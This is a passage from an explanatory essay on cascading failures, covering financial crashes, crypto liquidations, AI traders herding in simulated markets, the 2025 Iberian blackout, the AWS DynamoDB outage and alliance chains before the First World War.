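When *g* reaches 1, the rounds of selling stop shrinking, and the price keeps falling until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell, enough buyers turn up, or someone halts trading.

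The formula also implies that, as long as *g* stays constant, it equals the share of the total fall that forced sales caused. They account for 3 of the 5 percentage points when *g* is 0.6, and 18 of the 20 when it is 0.9.

Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, splits the gain into two quantities that researchers can sometimes measure: how much each dollar of sales moves the price, and how many dollars of forced sales a given fall triggers. Suppose a 1% fall triggers $30 million of forced sales, and each $10 million lowers the price by 0.2%. The gain is then 0.6. If some buyers leave, so that each $10 million lowers the price by 0.3%, the gain rises to 0.9. The total fall is then four times as large, even though the stop-loss orders and loans are unchanged.

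A falling price affects all owners at once, so no group of them can keep it out the way a tight-knit group could keep out an action in Morris's model. But the lower price also makes the investment cheaper for people with cash to spend, and if they buy quickly enough, the gain stays low.

### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On Monday 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell 22.6%. Bernhardt and Eckblad, in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*, describe it as still the largest one-day fall in US stock market history. Much of the debate since then has been about portfolio insurance, a strategy in which investors use a computer model to decide how many shares to hold, with fewer as prices fall and more as they rise. A member of the official task force recalled in Stories.Finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash* that investors were protecting $60–90 billion of shares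 this way.

Carlson's *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (2007) explains that the insurers usually sold stock index futures instead of shares. These futures are contracts whose value follows a share index, and they were cheaper to trade than shares. When heavy selling pushed futures below the price of the shares, other traders used computers to buy futures and sell shares. This lowered share prices, so the insurers had to sell more futures to follow their models. The Boston Fed's *Stock Market Crashes* (1993) calls this explanation the "cascade theory" and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view of the crash.

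The fall began on the Wednesday before, when news of a large trade deficit raised fears of higher interest rates and a bill in Congress threatened tax breaks that had encouraged takeovers. By Friday, the S&P 500 index had lost more than 9% in a week. Under their models, the insurers still had more to sell, and some other institutions guessed this and decided to sell first. So if other people know about a commitment to sell later, it can lower the price before anyone carries it out.

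On Monday the insurers made about 40% of the futures sales that didn't come from market makers, who buy and sell all day to keep a market running. The S&P 500 fell about 20% and its futures fell 29%. Margin calls at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the futures traded, were about ten times their usual size. The exchange collected money from the losers well before it paid the winners, which left traders short of cash just as the market needed buyers.

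Tuesday's events were a rough test of the cascade theory. The New York Stock Exchange stopped traders from using its automated system to sell shares against futures, and at 12:15 the CME suspended futures trading. Shares began to rebound, but fell again after futures trading resumed just past 1 p.m. This fits the theory, but the Federal Reserve had promised that morning to supply the financial system with cash, and the trading halts had other effects.

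Regulators and the CME disagreed about the role of portfolio insurance in the selling. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, thought it had made the selling faster and more concentrated, and had discouraged buyers who couldn't tell how much more selling was coming. The CME, whose own market was under suspicion, said portfolio insurance was only one of many sources of selling. The acting chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, said the trading records of large firms didn't match the pattern the cascade theory required.

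The 40% figure can't settle this because it is a share of sales in one market, not of the fall in prices. It also leaves out people who sold because prices were dropping but weren't following a program. The economist Robert Shiller surveyed investors shortly afterwards, and many told him they had reacted more to price movements than to any particular news. Their selling contributes to *g*, as the insurers' does. So the feedback may have caused most of Monday's fall even if portfolio insurance caused only a small part of it.

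People also stopped the chain from going further. Banks worried about lending to securities firms that faced huge margin calls, so officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York called the banks and asked them to keep lending. Citicorp's chairman said that after one such call, its loans to securities firms reached $1.4 billion on Tuesday, compared with a normal $200–400 million. The firms met their margin calls. Exchanges later adopted rules for pausing trading in a crash.

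### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, the official report by the staff of the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructs what followed. The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, so it tried to sell more when trading was heavier. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, but this time it took 20 minutes.

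High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought the first batches. They rarely hold much for long, so they soon began selling. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell about 3%. Then they started passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. All this trading counted as volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster. Although the program had no price rule, it was still part of the feedback loop because the crash increased trading volume.

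At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME paused futures trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to trigger when a chain of stop-loss orders would push the price more than 6 points, or a little over half a percent. During the pause, traders could still add, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts as prices fell, and it kept selling as they rose rapidly, finishing the remaining 40,000 or so by 2:51. It followed the same rule during the crash and the recovery, but by the recovery buyers had come back.

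*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) studied the trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and found no significant change in how their holdings moved with prices as the market fell, though slower market makers did change their behaviour. The 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't have absorbed an order of 75,000.

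The two accounts mostly agree on events, but they are not independent, because the official report drew on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis. The official report stresses how the program and the fast traders interacted, while Kirilenko and colleagues show that the fast traders were doing what they did every day. Just before the pause, these traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and prices dropped further. A rule that is harmless on ordinary days can therefore add to a crash without any malfunction.

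According to the official report, between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were reducing their holdings for longer than the day sold over 80,000 contracts, while those increasing them bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 of those contracts. Without it, these investors' purchases would have slightly exceeded their sales if everyone else had placed the same orders, but that is doubtful because many of them were reacting to the fall.

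The trouble then spread to individual shares. Many firms that normally offered to buy had set their systems to pause after a sharp price move, and some stopped trading altogether. With few buyers left, stop-loss orders from small investors pushed prices down further. Some shares sold for a penny because the only remaining offers to buy were token ones that market makers had posted to satisfy exchange rules. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40.

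News of Greece's debt crisis had helped push share indices down more than 4% before the crash. But news doesn't explain why they then dropped another 5–6% in a few minutes and quickly recovered, ending the day only about 3% down. Most of that sudden fall probably came from the selling itself and the lack of buyers.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Chinese imports. According to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*, bitcoin fell more than 14%, from $122,574 to $104,783, and a smaller coin called ATOM briefly dropped from $4 to a tenth of a cent on one exchange. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* (2025) reports that exchanges liquidated over $19 billion of positions in about a day, while the investment firm Galaxy counts over $17 billion. These figures are the total size of the bets, which were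 made mostly with borrowed money, rather than the traders' losses.

Most of the bets were perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a coin and never expire. Some exchanges let traders take positions worth up to 125 times their own money, so a 0.8% fall in the price can lose them all of it. When the price falls too fast for the exchange to close losing positions, the losers owe more than they have, and there isn't enough money to pay the winners.

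Exchanges first cover the gap from an insurance fund. If the fund runs out, they also close some of the winners' positions, which they call auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges rank the winners by profit multiplied by leverage, the size of a position relative to the trader's own money. For example, a trader with a 50% profit and ten times leverage scores 5 and loses their position before one with an 80% profit and two times leverage, who scores 1.6. Chitra found that one exchange, Hyperliquid, closed $2.1 billion of positions this way in 12 minutes. It closed more than it needed to, which cost the winners an estimated $45–52 million in profits.

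Closing winning positions protects the exchange but can create new sellers. A market maker might own coins and also hold a bet that their price will fall, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. CoinMarketCap's *October Crypto Crash Left Market Makers Holding Coins, BitMEX Reports* describes how exchanges closed the profitable half of such pairs. This left the market makers holding coins that were falling in price, which gave them a reason to sell.

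Hyperliquid publishes every trade, so Garcia Seuma could measure the gain during the crash. It was about 0.03 the day before, nearly 0.2 in the first half-hour of the crash and 0.14 in the next 50 minutes. A second method gave a similar result. Forced sales on the open market came to $644 million in the first half-hour and $733 million by the end, 1.14 times as much, which implies a gain of 0.12.

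The gain *g* is the share of the fall due to forced sales, so the loop within this exchange caused between an eighth and a fifth of the fall. Hyperliquid's backstop, a fund that takes over failing positions directly instead of selling them on the open market, probably kept the gain lower. It absorbed 63% of the forced sales, including $576 million of the $641 million in the worst minute.

The gain across all exchanges could be much higher than the gain on any one of them, because forced sales on one exchange lower the shared price and so trigger sales on the others. Suppose there are five exchanges, and on each a 1% fall causes sales that lower the shared price by 0.15%. A measurement of one exchange would show a gain of 0.15, but the gain for the whole market would be 0.75, and a 2% fall would become 8%. Nobody has measured the real figure. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), an earlier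 study in the same series, notes that Binance, one of the largest exchanges, has stopped publishing its detailed liquidation records.

The formula is also better at explaining a crash than at predicting one. Garcia Seuma used data on seven crypto crashes from 2022 to 2025 to test whether an initial wave of selling grew more when the gain had been higher beforehand, and found no sign that it did. The gain can change within minutes. In all seven crashes, each dollar of sales began to move the price much more than usual as buyers withdrew.

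The tariff news was therefore necessary, but neither the news nor the loop that researchers could observe explains how far prices fell. The withdrawal of buyers and the loop between exchanges probably account for much of the rest. Unlike in May 2010, the market didn't simply recover. FTI Consulting described a wider sell-off that was still under way in December, which suggests that investors had also changed their minds about what the coins were worth.

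### Loans with a public trigger

Smart-contract lending has no banker who could be asked to be patient, as the Federal Reserve could ask in 1987. A borrower might deposit $150 worth of the cryptocurrency ether in a contract and borrow $100, on terms that allow liquidation once the deposit is worth less than $125. If ether falls by more than a sixth, anyone may repay some of the loan and take part of the deposit at a profit. The borrower can prevent this by adding ether or repaying early, but can't cancel the rule or get more time.

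Anyone can also look up the loan and work out which price would trigger a sale. Traders in 1987 had to guess how much the insurers still had to sell, but traders watching smart contracts can add up the pending sales. They may then sell first or try to push the price down to a level where many loans will fail.

Perez, Werner and colleagues (2020) found in *Liquidations* that a price change of only 3% could make more than $10 million of loans liable to liquidation on Compound, one of the main smart-contract lenders. The gain depends both on this sensitivity and on how far the price would fall if liquidators sold $10 million of collateral. The price might hardly fall at all in a busy market, but it might fall a great deal in a crash.

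According to *Automated Risk Management Mechanisms in DeFi Lending Protocols* (2025), earlier research found that liquidators sell collateral while prices are falling, which lowers prices further and exposes more loans. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) cites evidence that such cascades can leave a lending system unable to pay its depositors if collateral loses value quickly. In its own comparison of lending systems, however, a 1% rise in liquidations was associated with only a 0.01% fall in the value of deposits. Most liquidations seem to do little harm to the wider system, as one would expect if the gain is usually low.

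### AI traders that act alike

Traders' mistakes tend to cancel out when one trader sells too cheaply and another pays too much, but they add up when everyone makes the same mistake. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested this by having language models of varying ability trade in simulated markets. The leading models tended to push prices away from their proper value at the same time, and more capable models did so more consistently.

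*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. A market with thousands of AI traders could therefore contain very few independent opinions.

However, some evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that Hansen and Lee (2025) reran a herding experiment with language models in place of finance professionals. Each participant received private information and could see what others had done. The models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and copied others much less often.

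These findings are compatible, because traders who don't copy each other can still all sell at once if they read the same news and reason about it in the same way. That would be a common cause rather than contagion, at least at first. But their sales would lower the price and trigger other people's stop-loss orders and liquidations, so a larger *x* would enter the same loop.

AI traders could also change *g*. Buying when a price looks too low reduces the gain, while selling because the price is falling increases it. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models traded in simulated markets of six traders. The most advanced models generally traded on what an asset was worth, but switched to following trends when the traders around them did. A model tested alone, or only alongside copies of itself, could therefore appear to steady prices even if it would not do so in a mixed market.

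Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments and simulations, and *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* points out that nobody has yet tested whether AI traders herd more under stress, when herding would matter most. Meanwhile, a fall in prices could trigger more selling than before. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report* noted that borrowing to invest in shares had increased substantially since December 2025, and more borrowing means more margin calls for each 1% fall, whether the traders are people or programs.

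## Overload and protective shutdown in power grids and computing

When a power line shuts down, its load shifts to other lines, much as traders who sell in a hurry lower the price of what other owners hold. Power lines, power stations and computer servers all have automatic protection that switches them off before they are damaged. This protection works like a conditional commitment, because the owner sets the trigger in advance and the protection acts too fast for anyone to overrule it.

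### Four power lines

Suppose four identical parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts (MW), and each disconnects, or trips, if its load exceeds 75 MW. If a falling tree takes out one line, the other three have to carry 240 MW, or 80 MW each, so they all trip and the power goes off. If the limit were 85 MW, those three would stay connected.

That margin covers only one fault. If a second line fails before engineers repair the first, the remaining two have to carry 120 MW each, and they trip.

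Unlike a firm that absorbs part of a loss, a line that trips passes on its whole load, including whatever it took over from other lines. Suppose the three lines that survive a fault can carry 75, 110 and 200 MW, and each now has to carry 80 MW. Only the 75 MW line trips at first. The other two then get 120 MW each, so the 110 MW line trips, and the last line gets all 240 MW and trips too. These two lines could have carried their loads after the original fault, but the load passed on by the lines that tripped afterwards overloaded them.

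### One overloaded node in a large network

Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, extended this idea to networks with thousands of nodes. Their model works like this:

1. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of electricity or data along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that run through it.
2. Each node can carry (1 + *α*) times its initial load, where *α* is the safety margin. If *α* is 0.2, every node has 20% to spare.
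3. One node fails. The paths that ran through it take other routes, which changes the loads elsewhere.
4. Any node above its capacity also fails, and the paths shift again. This continues until no node has too much load.

Motter and Lai removed one of the most heavily loaded nodes from several networks:

| Network | Safety margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **5,000 nodes, a few with very many links** | 20% | More than 3,000 nodes fail or get cut off |
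| **5,000 nodes with three links each** | 5% | No cascade |
| **Map of the internet, 6,474 nodes** | Up to 40% | More than 20% of nodes can get cut off |
| **Western US power grid, 4,941 nodes** | 100% | The largest connected part shrinks by more than half |

Removing a random node rarely did much damage, because most nodes carry little.

Uneven loads are dangerous because each node's spare capacity depends on its own normal load. Suppose a town has two bridges that each carry 500 cars an hour and could carry twice as many. If one closes, the other can take all the traffic. But if one bridge normally carries 900 cars an hour and the other 100, and each can still carry twice its normal load, the small bridge can carry only 200 and can't replace the large one.

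In the power grid, removing the nodes with the most load caused a large cascade, but removing those with the most links did not. The number of links a node has therefore does not reliably indicate how dangerous its failure would be.

An overload can also cause failures far from the original fault. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) shows this in simulations of a version of the model in which links fail instead of nodes. Although a ring of stable nodes can contain a cascade in Watts's model, a ring of undamaged power lines may not, because the load passes through the lines and overloads something further away.

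However, the model is a poor guide to how a particular grid would behave. Electricity divides among all the available routes, with more flowing where resistance is lower, instead of taking only the shortest path. It also flows from power stations to customers, not between every pair of nodes. Motter and Lai's result for the western United States therefore describes what could happen on a map of that grid if electricity moved like data packets. They mention a real cascade there on 10 August 1996 but don't try to reproduce it in their simulations.

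### Two networks that need each other

Power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need power. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

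Some nodes in network A fail at random, and their partners in network B fail too. This cuts other nodes in B off from the main body, so their partners in A fail, which cuts off more of A. The failures go back and forth until no more nodes are cut off.

Suppose a share *p* of the nodes survives the initial damage, and nodes have an average of *k* links placed at random. In a very large single network, the share *S* that still works at the end satisfies

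*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))

The part in brackets is the chance that a node has a connection to the main body. With two networks, a node and its partner both need one, so the chance is squared:

*S* = *p*(1 − e^(−*kS*))²

With an average of four links, the equations give these results:

| Nodes that fail at first | Still working, single network | Still working, two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
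| **35%** | 59% | 46% |
| **38%** | 55% | 37% |
| **39%** | 54% | 0% |
| **50%** | 40% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and falls apart completely only when 75% of its nodes fail initially. The two dependent networks drop from 37% working to none when another 1% of nodes fail. When few nodes are left, each has only a small chance of a connection in one network and the square of that chance of a connection in both, so a small remnant can hold together in a single network but not in the pair.

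Buldyrev and colleagues also showed that the collapse takes many rounds if the initial damage is just above the limit. Someone watching the early rounds might think the cascade was about to stop.

A few nodes with many links help a single network withstand random failures, but they make two networks that depend on each other more vulnerable, because a node with a hundred links may depend on a node in the other network that has only one.

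Real infrastructure rarely depends so completely on a single partner. A control centre may have a generator, and a power station can often run for a while without instructions. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 began inside the power grid, and involved this kind of dependence mainly during the recovery. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, phone systems failed at power stations and local network companies, which slowed the restart.

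### The Iberian blackout

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 hit more than 50 million people and lasted up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published a factual report in October 2025 and a final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the blackout as the most severe in Europe for over 20 years and the first of its kind. Large blackouts usually happen because lines trip one after another (Bialek, *Iberian blackout*, 2026). In this one, power stations disconnected because the voltage was too high.

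Equipment throughout the grid helps keep voltage steady. Some of it lowers the voltage by absorbing reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth without doing useful work. Wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to the electricity they produced, so when a plant reduced its output or disconnected, it absorbed less and the voltage rose. Lines that carry little electricity also raise the voltage.

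High voltage can damage a plant, so automatic protection disconnects it. The disconnected plant stops absorbing reactive power from the grid, which raises the voltage for the plants still running.

In the half-hour before the blackout, the power and voltage twice began to swing up and down. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, which calmed the swings but raised the voltage. During the swings they also switched off some reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, and they had to switch these back on by hand. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) shows that only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32.

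This is what happened next, according to the panel's final report and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, a summary of the factual report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| **12:32:00–12:32:57** | Small wind and solar plants lose 208 MW; demand from local networks rises by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels disconnect |
| **12:32:57** | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
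| **12:33:16** | Solar plants near Badajoz trip, cutting off 727 MW |
| **12:33:17–12:33:18** | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip, cutting off 928 MW |
| **12:33:19** | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe; automatic systems begin cutting off customers |
| **12:33:20** | The link to Morocco trips |
| **12:33:21** | The main lines to France trip |
| **12:33:24** | The last link to France trips and the system collapses |

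The three main losses were 355, 727 and 928 MW, and the gaps between them shrank from 19 seconds to about one second. This pattern is consistent with a gain above 1 but doesn't measure it. Large plants were also reducing their output, which raised the voltage, and the factual report could not explain the trips near Badajoz. In June 2026, Bialek said the causes of many trips were still unknown because operators have so little data on small plants.

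Voltage played much the same role as price did in the market crashes. Many plants responded to the same signal, and their responses changed it for the others.

### Protection that worked and protection that didn't

Some devices worked as designed and the whole system still failed, but the panel found that many plants' protection settings did not meet the rules. Power Magazine reports that some plants disconnected at voltages they should have withstood, and others tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass.

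Even correct settings would have left little room for error. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt grid to reach 435 kilovolts, while the usual European limit is 420. Some plants were required to stay connected only up to 435 kilovolts, so they could be about to disconnect while the voltage was still just within the grid's limit.

The automatic system for cutting off customers worked as designed. It responds to a fall in the grid's frequency, which normally means that there is too little generation to meet demand, and cutting demand is the right response to such a shortage. But Bialek explains that cutting off customers also lightened the load on the lines and disconnected equipment that absorbed reactive power, so the voltage, which was already rising, rose further and more plants tripped.

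The panel's simulations suggest that more reserve equipment to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that Spain and Portugal would have lost synchronism with the rest of the European grid even with much more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency. Some commentators had blamed a lack of inertia for the cascade.

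A plant's owner pays for a damaged transformer but bears only a tiny part of the cost of a national blackout, so cautious settings can make sense for each owner and still endanger the grid. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), called for a review of these settings to prevent "incorrect disconnections". In December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the regulator had worked out its first fines over the blackout, for minor breaches. The operator is under investigation too, as one of the regulator's three most serious cases is against its parent company, Redeia.

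### How one request becomes 27

Computer programs often guard against lost requests by resending a request if no answer arrives within a set time.

Suppose a shopping app sends a request to a web server, which calls an order system, which queries a database. The app, the server and the order system each try up to three times. If the database isn't answering, the order system sends it three requests before reporting a failure. The web server then tries the order system twice more, which brings the total to nine database requests. The app then tries the web server twice more, so one button press by the customer leads to 27 database requests.

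Retries add little work when failures are rare. If each request to the database fails with probability *q*, independently of the others, the average number of requests per customer is

(1 − *q*²⁷)/(1 − *q*)

This comes to 1.01 if 1% of requests fail, 2 if half fail, 9.4 if 90% fail and 27 if all fail. The database therefore gets the most extra work when it is least able to handle it. Without the limit of 27, the figure would equal the sum for a cascade with a gain of *q*.

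A team that builds one layer may not know how many other layers also retry. According to ACM Queue, most systems in a data centre depend on others, each with its own time limits and retries, which together can cause a chain of delays and failures.

### Failures that outlast their cause

Sometimes a system stays overloaded after the original problem has gone, because its own responses keep it overloaded. Bronson, Charapko and colleagues (2021), in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, called this a metastable failure. In an ordinary overload, by contrast, a website slows down during a rush and speeds up again afterwards.

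Suppose a server can answer 100 requests a second, in the order they arrive, and customers send 80. Each customer's app waits two seconds for an answer and tries up to three times. The server normally answers at once, so the apps don't retry.

Now the server stops for five seconds. By the time it restarts, 720 requests are waiting, including retries, and clearing them would take more than seven seconds. Every answer arrives after the app has stopped waiting for it, so every app sends all three requests. The server receives 240 requests a second but can answer only 100. The queue keeps growing, and no customer gets a useful answer, even though the server is working as fast as before.

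The fault is over and demand is no higher than before, but the server won't recover by itself. Because each customer sends three requests, the queue will start to shrink only if demand drops below about 33 customers a second. Engineers could also empty the queue or stop the retries, and the server would again handle all 80 customers a second.

The server in this example has no bug or broken part. Bronson and colleagues, drawing on a decade of experience with very large systems, found that the root cause is often a feature meant to make a system more efficient or reliable. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) studied 22 metastable failures they found in public incident reports, from small firms to some of the largest companies. Public reports can show that these failures are widespread, but not what share of all outages they cause.

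Brooker (2021) thought the original paper was important but objected that it overstated how new the problem was, since control engineers and health care researchers had long known of similar problems. A hospital can get stuck in the same way if its staff spend so much time handling complaints about delays that they treat fewer patients.

Engineers may be able to find some of these vulnerabilities before they cause a failure. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable. In the example, the server is vulnerable between about 33 and 100 customers a second, where it can either run normally or stay stuck. A server handling 80 customers a second can therefore run normally for years, then get stuck after a five-second fault.

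### The AWS outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, one of its main databases, became unreachable in AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two copies of the same program.

Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. One program writes plans for which addresses to list, and three copies of another program, called Enactors, put the plans into effect. AWS runs three so that the others can carry on if one fails. That night, two of them interfered with each other:

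1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. Meanwhile, the second Enactor applied a much newer plan.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
4. The second Enactor, which was clearing away old plans, deleted the one now in use. DynamoDB's main address had nothing left in it.

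The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could fix, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

The wider disruption lasted nearly 12 more hours. EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers, keeps a lease on each physical machine and renews it every few minutes. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so many leases expired while it was down overnight, and EC2 couldn't start new virtual computers on those machines. When DynamoDB came back, the lease manager had so many leases to renew that its attempts timed out. It then queued more attempts, just as the apps had kept resending requests to the stuck server.

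AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and it fits the definition of a metastable failure. Engineers had no established procedure for it. At 4:14 a.m. they began to limit incoming work and restart the lease managers, which emptied the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

The recovery then caused further problems. EC2 could start virtual computers again, but a backlog of updates meant some had no working network connection yet. Automatic health checks, which remove faulty machines from service, began to fail even where the machines were healthy. They repeatedly removed machines and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays caused another automatic system to take more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off that automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped.

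Many of the first failures had a common cause, because the services all needed DynamoDB. The later failures formed a chain in which one system's recovery work overloaded the next. The chain didn't stop virtual computers that were running before the outage, because they didn't need a new lease to continue.

Unlike the grid operators in Spain, AWS's engineers had hours to act and could switch off a harmful rule, but they first had to identify it. To stay open, the Support Center, where customers report problems, had a rule to bypass the system that looks up customers' accounts if that system failed to respond. That night the account system responded with invalid answers, so the bypass never started and the Support Center turned away legitimate customers.

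## Alliances and automated retaliation

Governments, like the owners of power stations, decide in advance how they will respond to an emergency. In a mutual-defence treaty, each country promises to fight if a third country attacks the other, so the third country's decision triggers the commitment. When many countries have such treaties, a war between two of them could draw in the rest, just as the stoppage at firm A reached firm E.

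### July and August 1914

The usual example is the First World War. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, which blamed Serbia. Less than six weeks later, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

| Date | Step | Did a treaty or plan require it? |
|---|---|---|
| **28 July** | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia | No; Serbia had accepted most of its demands |
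| **30 July** | Russia orders its whole army to mobilise | No; Russia had no treaty to defend Serbia |
| **1 August** | France mobilises | Yes, under its military convention with Russia |
| **1 August** | Germany declares war on Russia | Not by treaty; Germany had promised to help if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary, which it hadn't done |
| **3–4 August** | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium | Not by treaty, but Germany's only war plan began this way |
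| **4 August** | Britain declares war on Germany | Debatable; Britain had guaranteed Belgium's neutrality in 1839, but the cabinet thought its response was more a matter of policy than of law |

Germany had made its commitment to Austria-Hungary much more dangerous on 5 July, when it promised support whatever Austria-Hungary did about Serbia. Their treaty covered a Russian attack, but this "blank cheque" dropped that condition and let Austria-Hungary decide when to draw Germany into a war.

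The military plans were harder to escape than the treaties. Tsar Nicholas II approved full mobilisation on 29 July, cancelled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, and ordered it again the next day. His generals had told him that mobilising only part of the army would wreck the plan for mobilising all of it. On 1 August the German emperor, who wrongly believed that Britain would keep France out of the war, asked to send his whole army east. His chief of staff replied that nobody could improvise moving a million men. The staff had stopped preparing a separate plan for the east a year earlier.

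Italy and Romania were allied to Austria-Hungary and Germany, but they stayed neutral instead of following the chain of alliances into war. Italy argued that its treaty was defensive and that Austria-Hungary had started the war.

Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, explain the outbreak of war in 1914 more by the allies' dependence on each other than by their treaties. A country that depends on an ally for its survival has to follow it into a reckless war, like a prisoner on a chain gang who is dragged along when another jumps off a cliff. This is more likely when leaders think attacking is easier than defending, because an ally might fall before help arrives. When they think defending is easier, they tend to wait and leave the fighting to others, which the paper calls buck-passing.

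*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects both the theory and its main example. It draws on research about how allies restrain each other and on newer histories of 1914. Many historians also put more weight on what leaders wanted. Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany's leaders had been willing to risk a general war to expand their power.

The treaty record supports the critics, since most of the steps that widened the war went beyond what any treaty required. Nearly the same alliances had existed during the Balkan wars of 1912–13, when Germany held Austria-Hungary back and no general war followed. But the war plans did make the leaders' choices worse. By 1 August 1914 the German emperor could still choose between war and peace, but his staff had left him no way to fight Russia without also attacking France.

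### Whether alliances spread or prevent war

Wayman studied the major powers from 1816 to 1965 in *Bipolarity and War* and found that war was more likely when their alliances formed two opposing blocs. However, wars were smaller when two countries held most of the power. These findings are correlations, and countries that expect a war also look for allies, so the expectation of war may partly explain the blocs.

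The effect of an alliance also depends on what the allies promise. The political scientist Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that countries were less likely to face a military challenge if their allies had promised to defend them, and more likely to issue one if others had promised to join in or stay neutral. Germany's blank cheque resembles a promise to join in, although it grew out of a defensive treaty.

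Leeds, Long and Mitchell estimated in 2000 that countries had honoured about three-quarters of the alliance commitments tested by war. If each link in a line of five countries had an independent 75% chance of holding, a war that started at one end would reach the other only 32% of the time. But if each country that joined the war triggered two more pledges, the gain would be 1.5 and the war would tend to spread. The true reliability of alliances may be higher than three-quarters, because attackers probably avoid countries whose allies look certain to help, so those pledges are never tested.

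Jackson and Nei (2014), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, present a model in which no pattern of alliances can both keep the peace and last unless countries trade. Trade gives countries a reason to keep more alliances, which makes them harder to attack. It also makes attacking an ally more costly.

Wars between countries were nearly ten times rarer in 1950–2000 than in 1850–1949, and trade networks have grown nearly fourfold since 1950, according to an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The timing fits the model, but it also fits other explanations, such as nuclear weapons. More links make the network safer in this model, whereas in Gai and Kapadia's banking model they could make large cascades rarer but bigger. Eighty years without a war between the great powers would be consistent with either model.

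### The Soviet "Dead Hand"

Nuclear deterrence relies on a promise to retaliate, and an attacker might hope to escape retaliation by killing the other side's leaders first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to remove that hope. The system began operating in 1985, according to an interview with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, summarised in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*.

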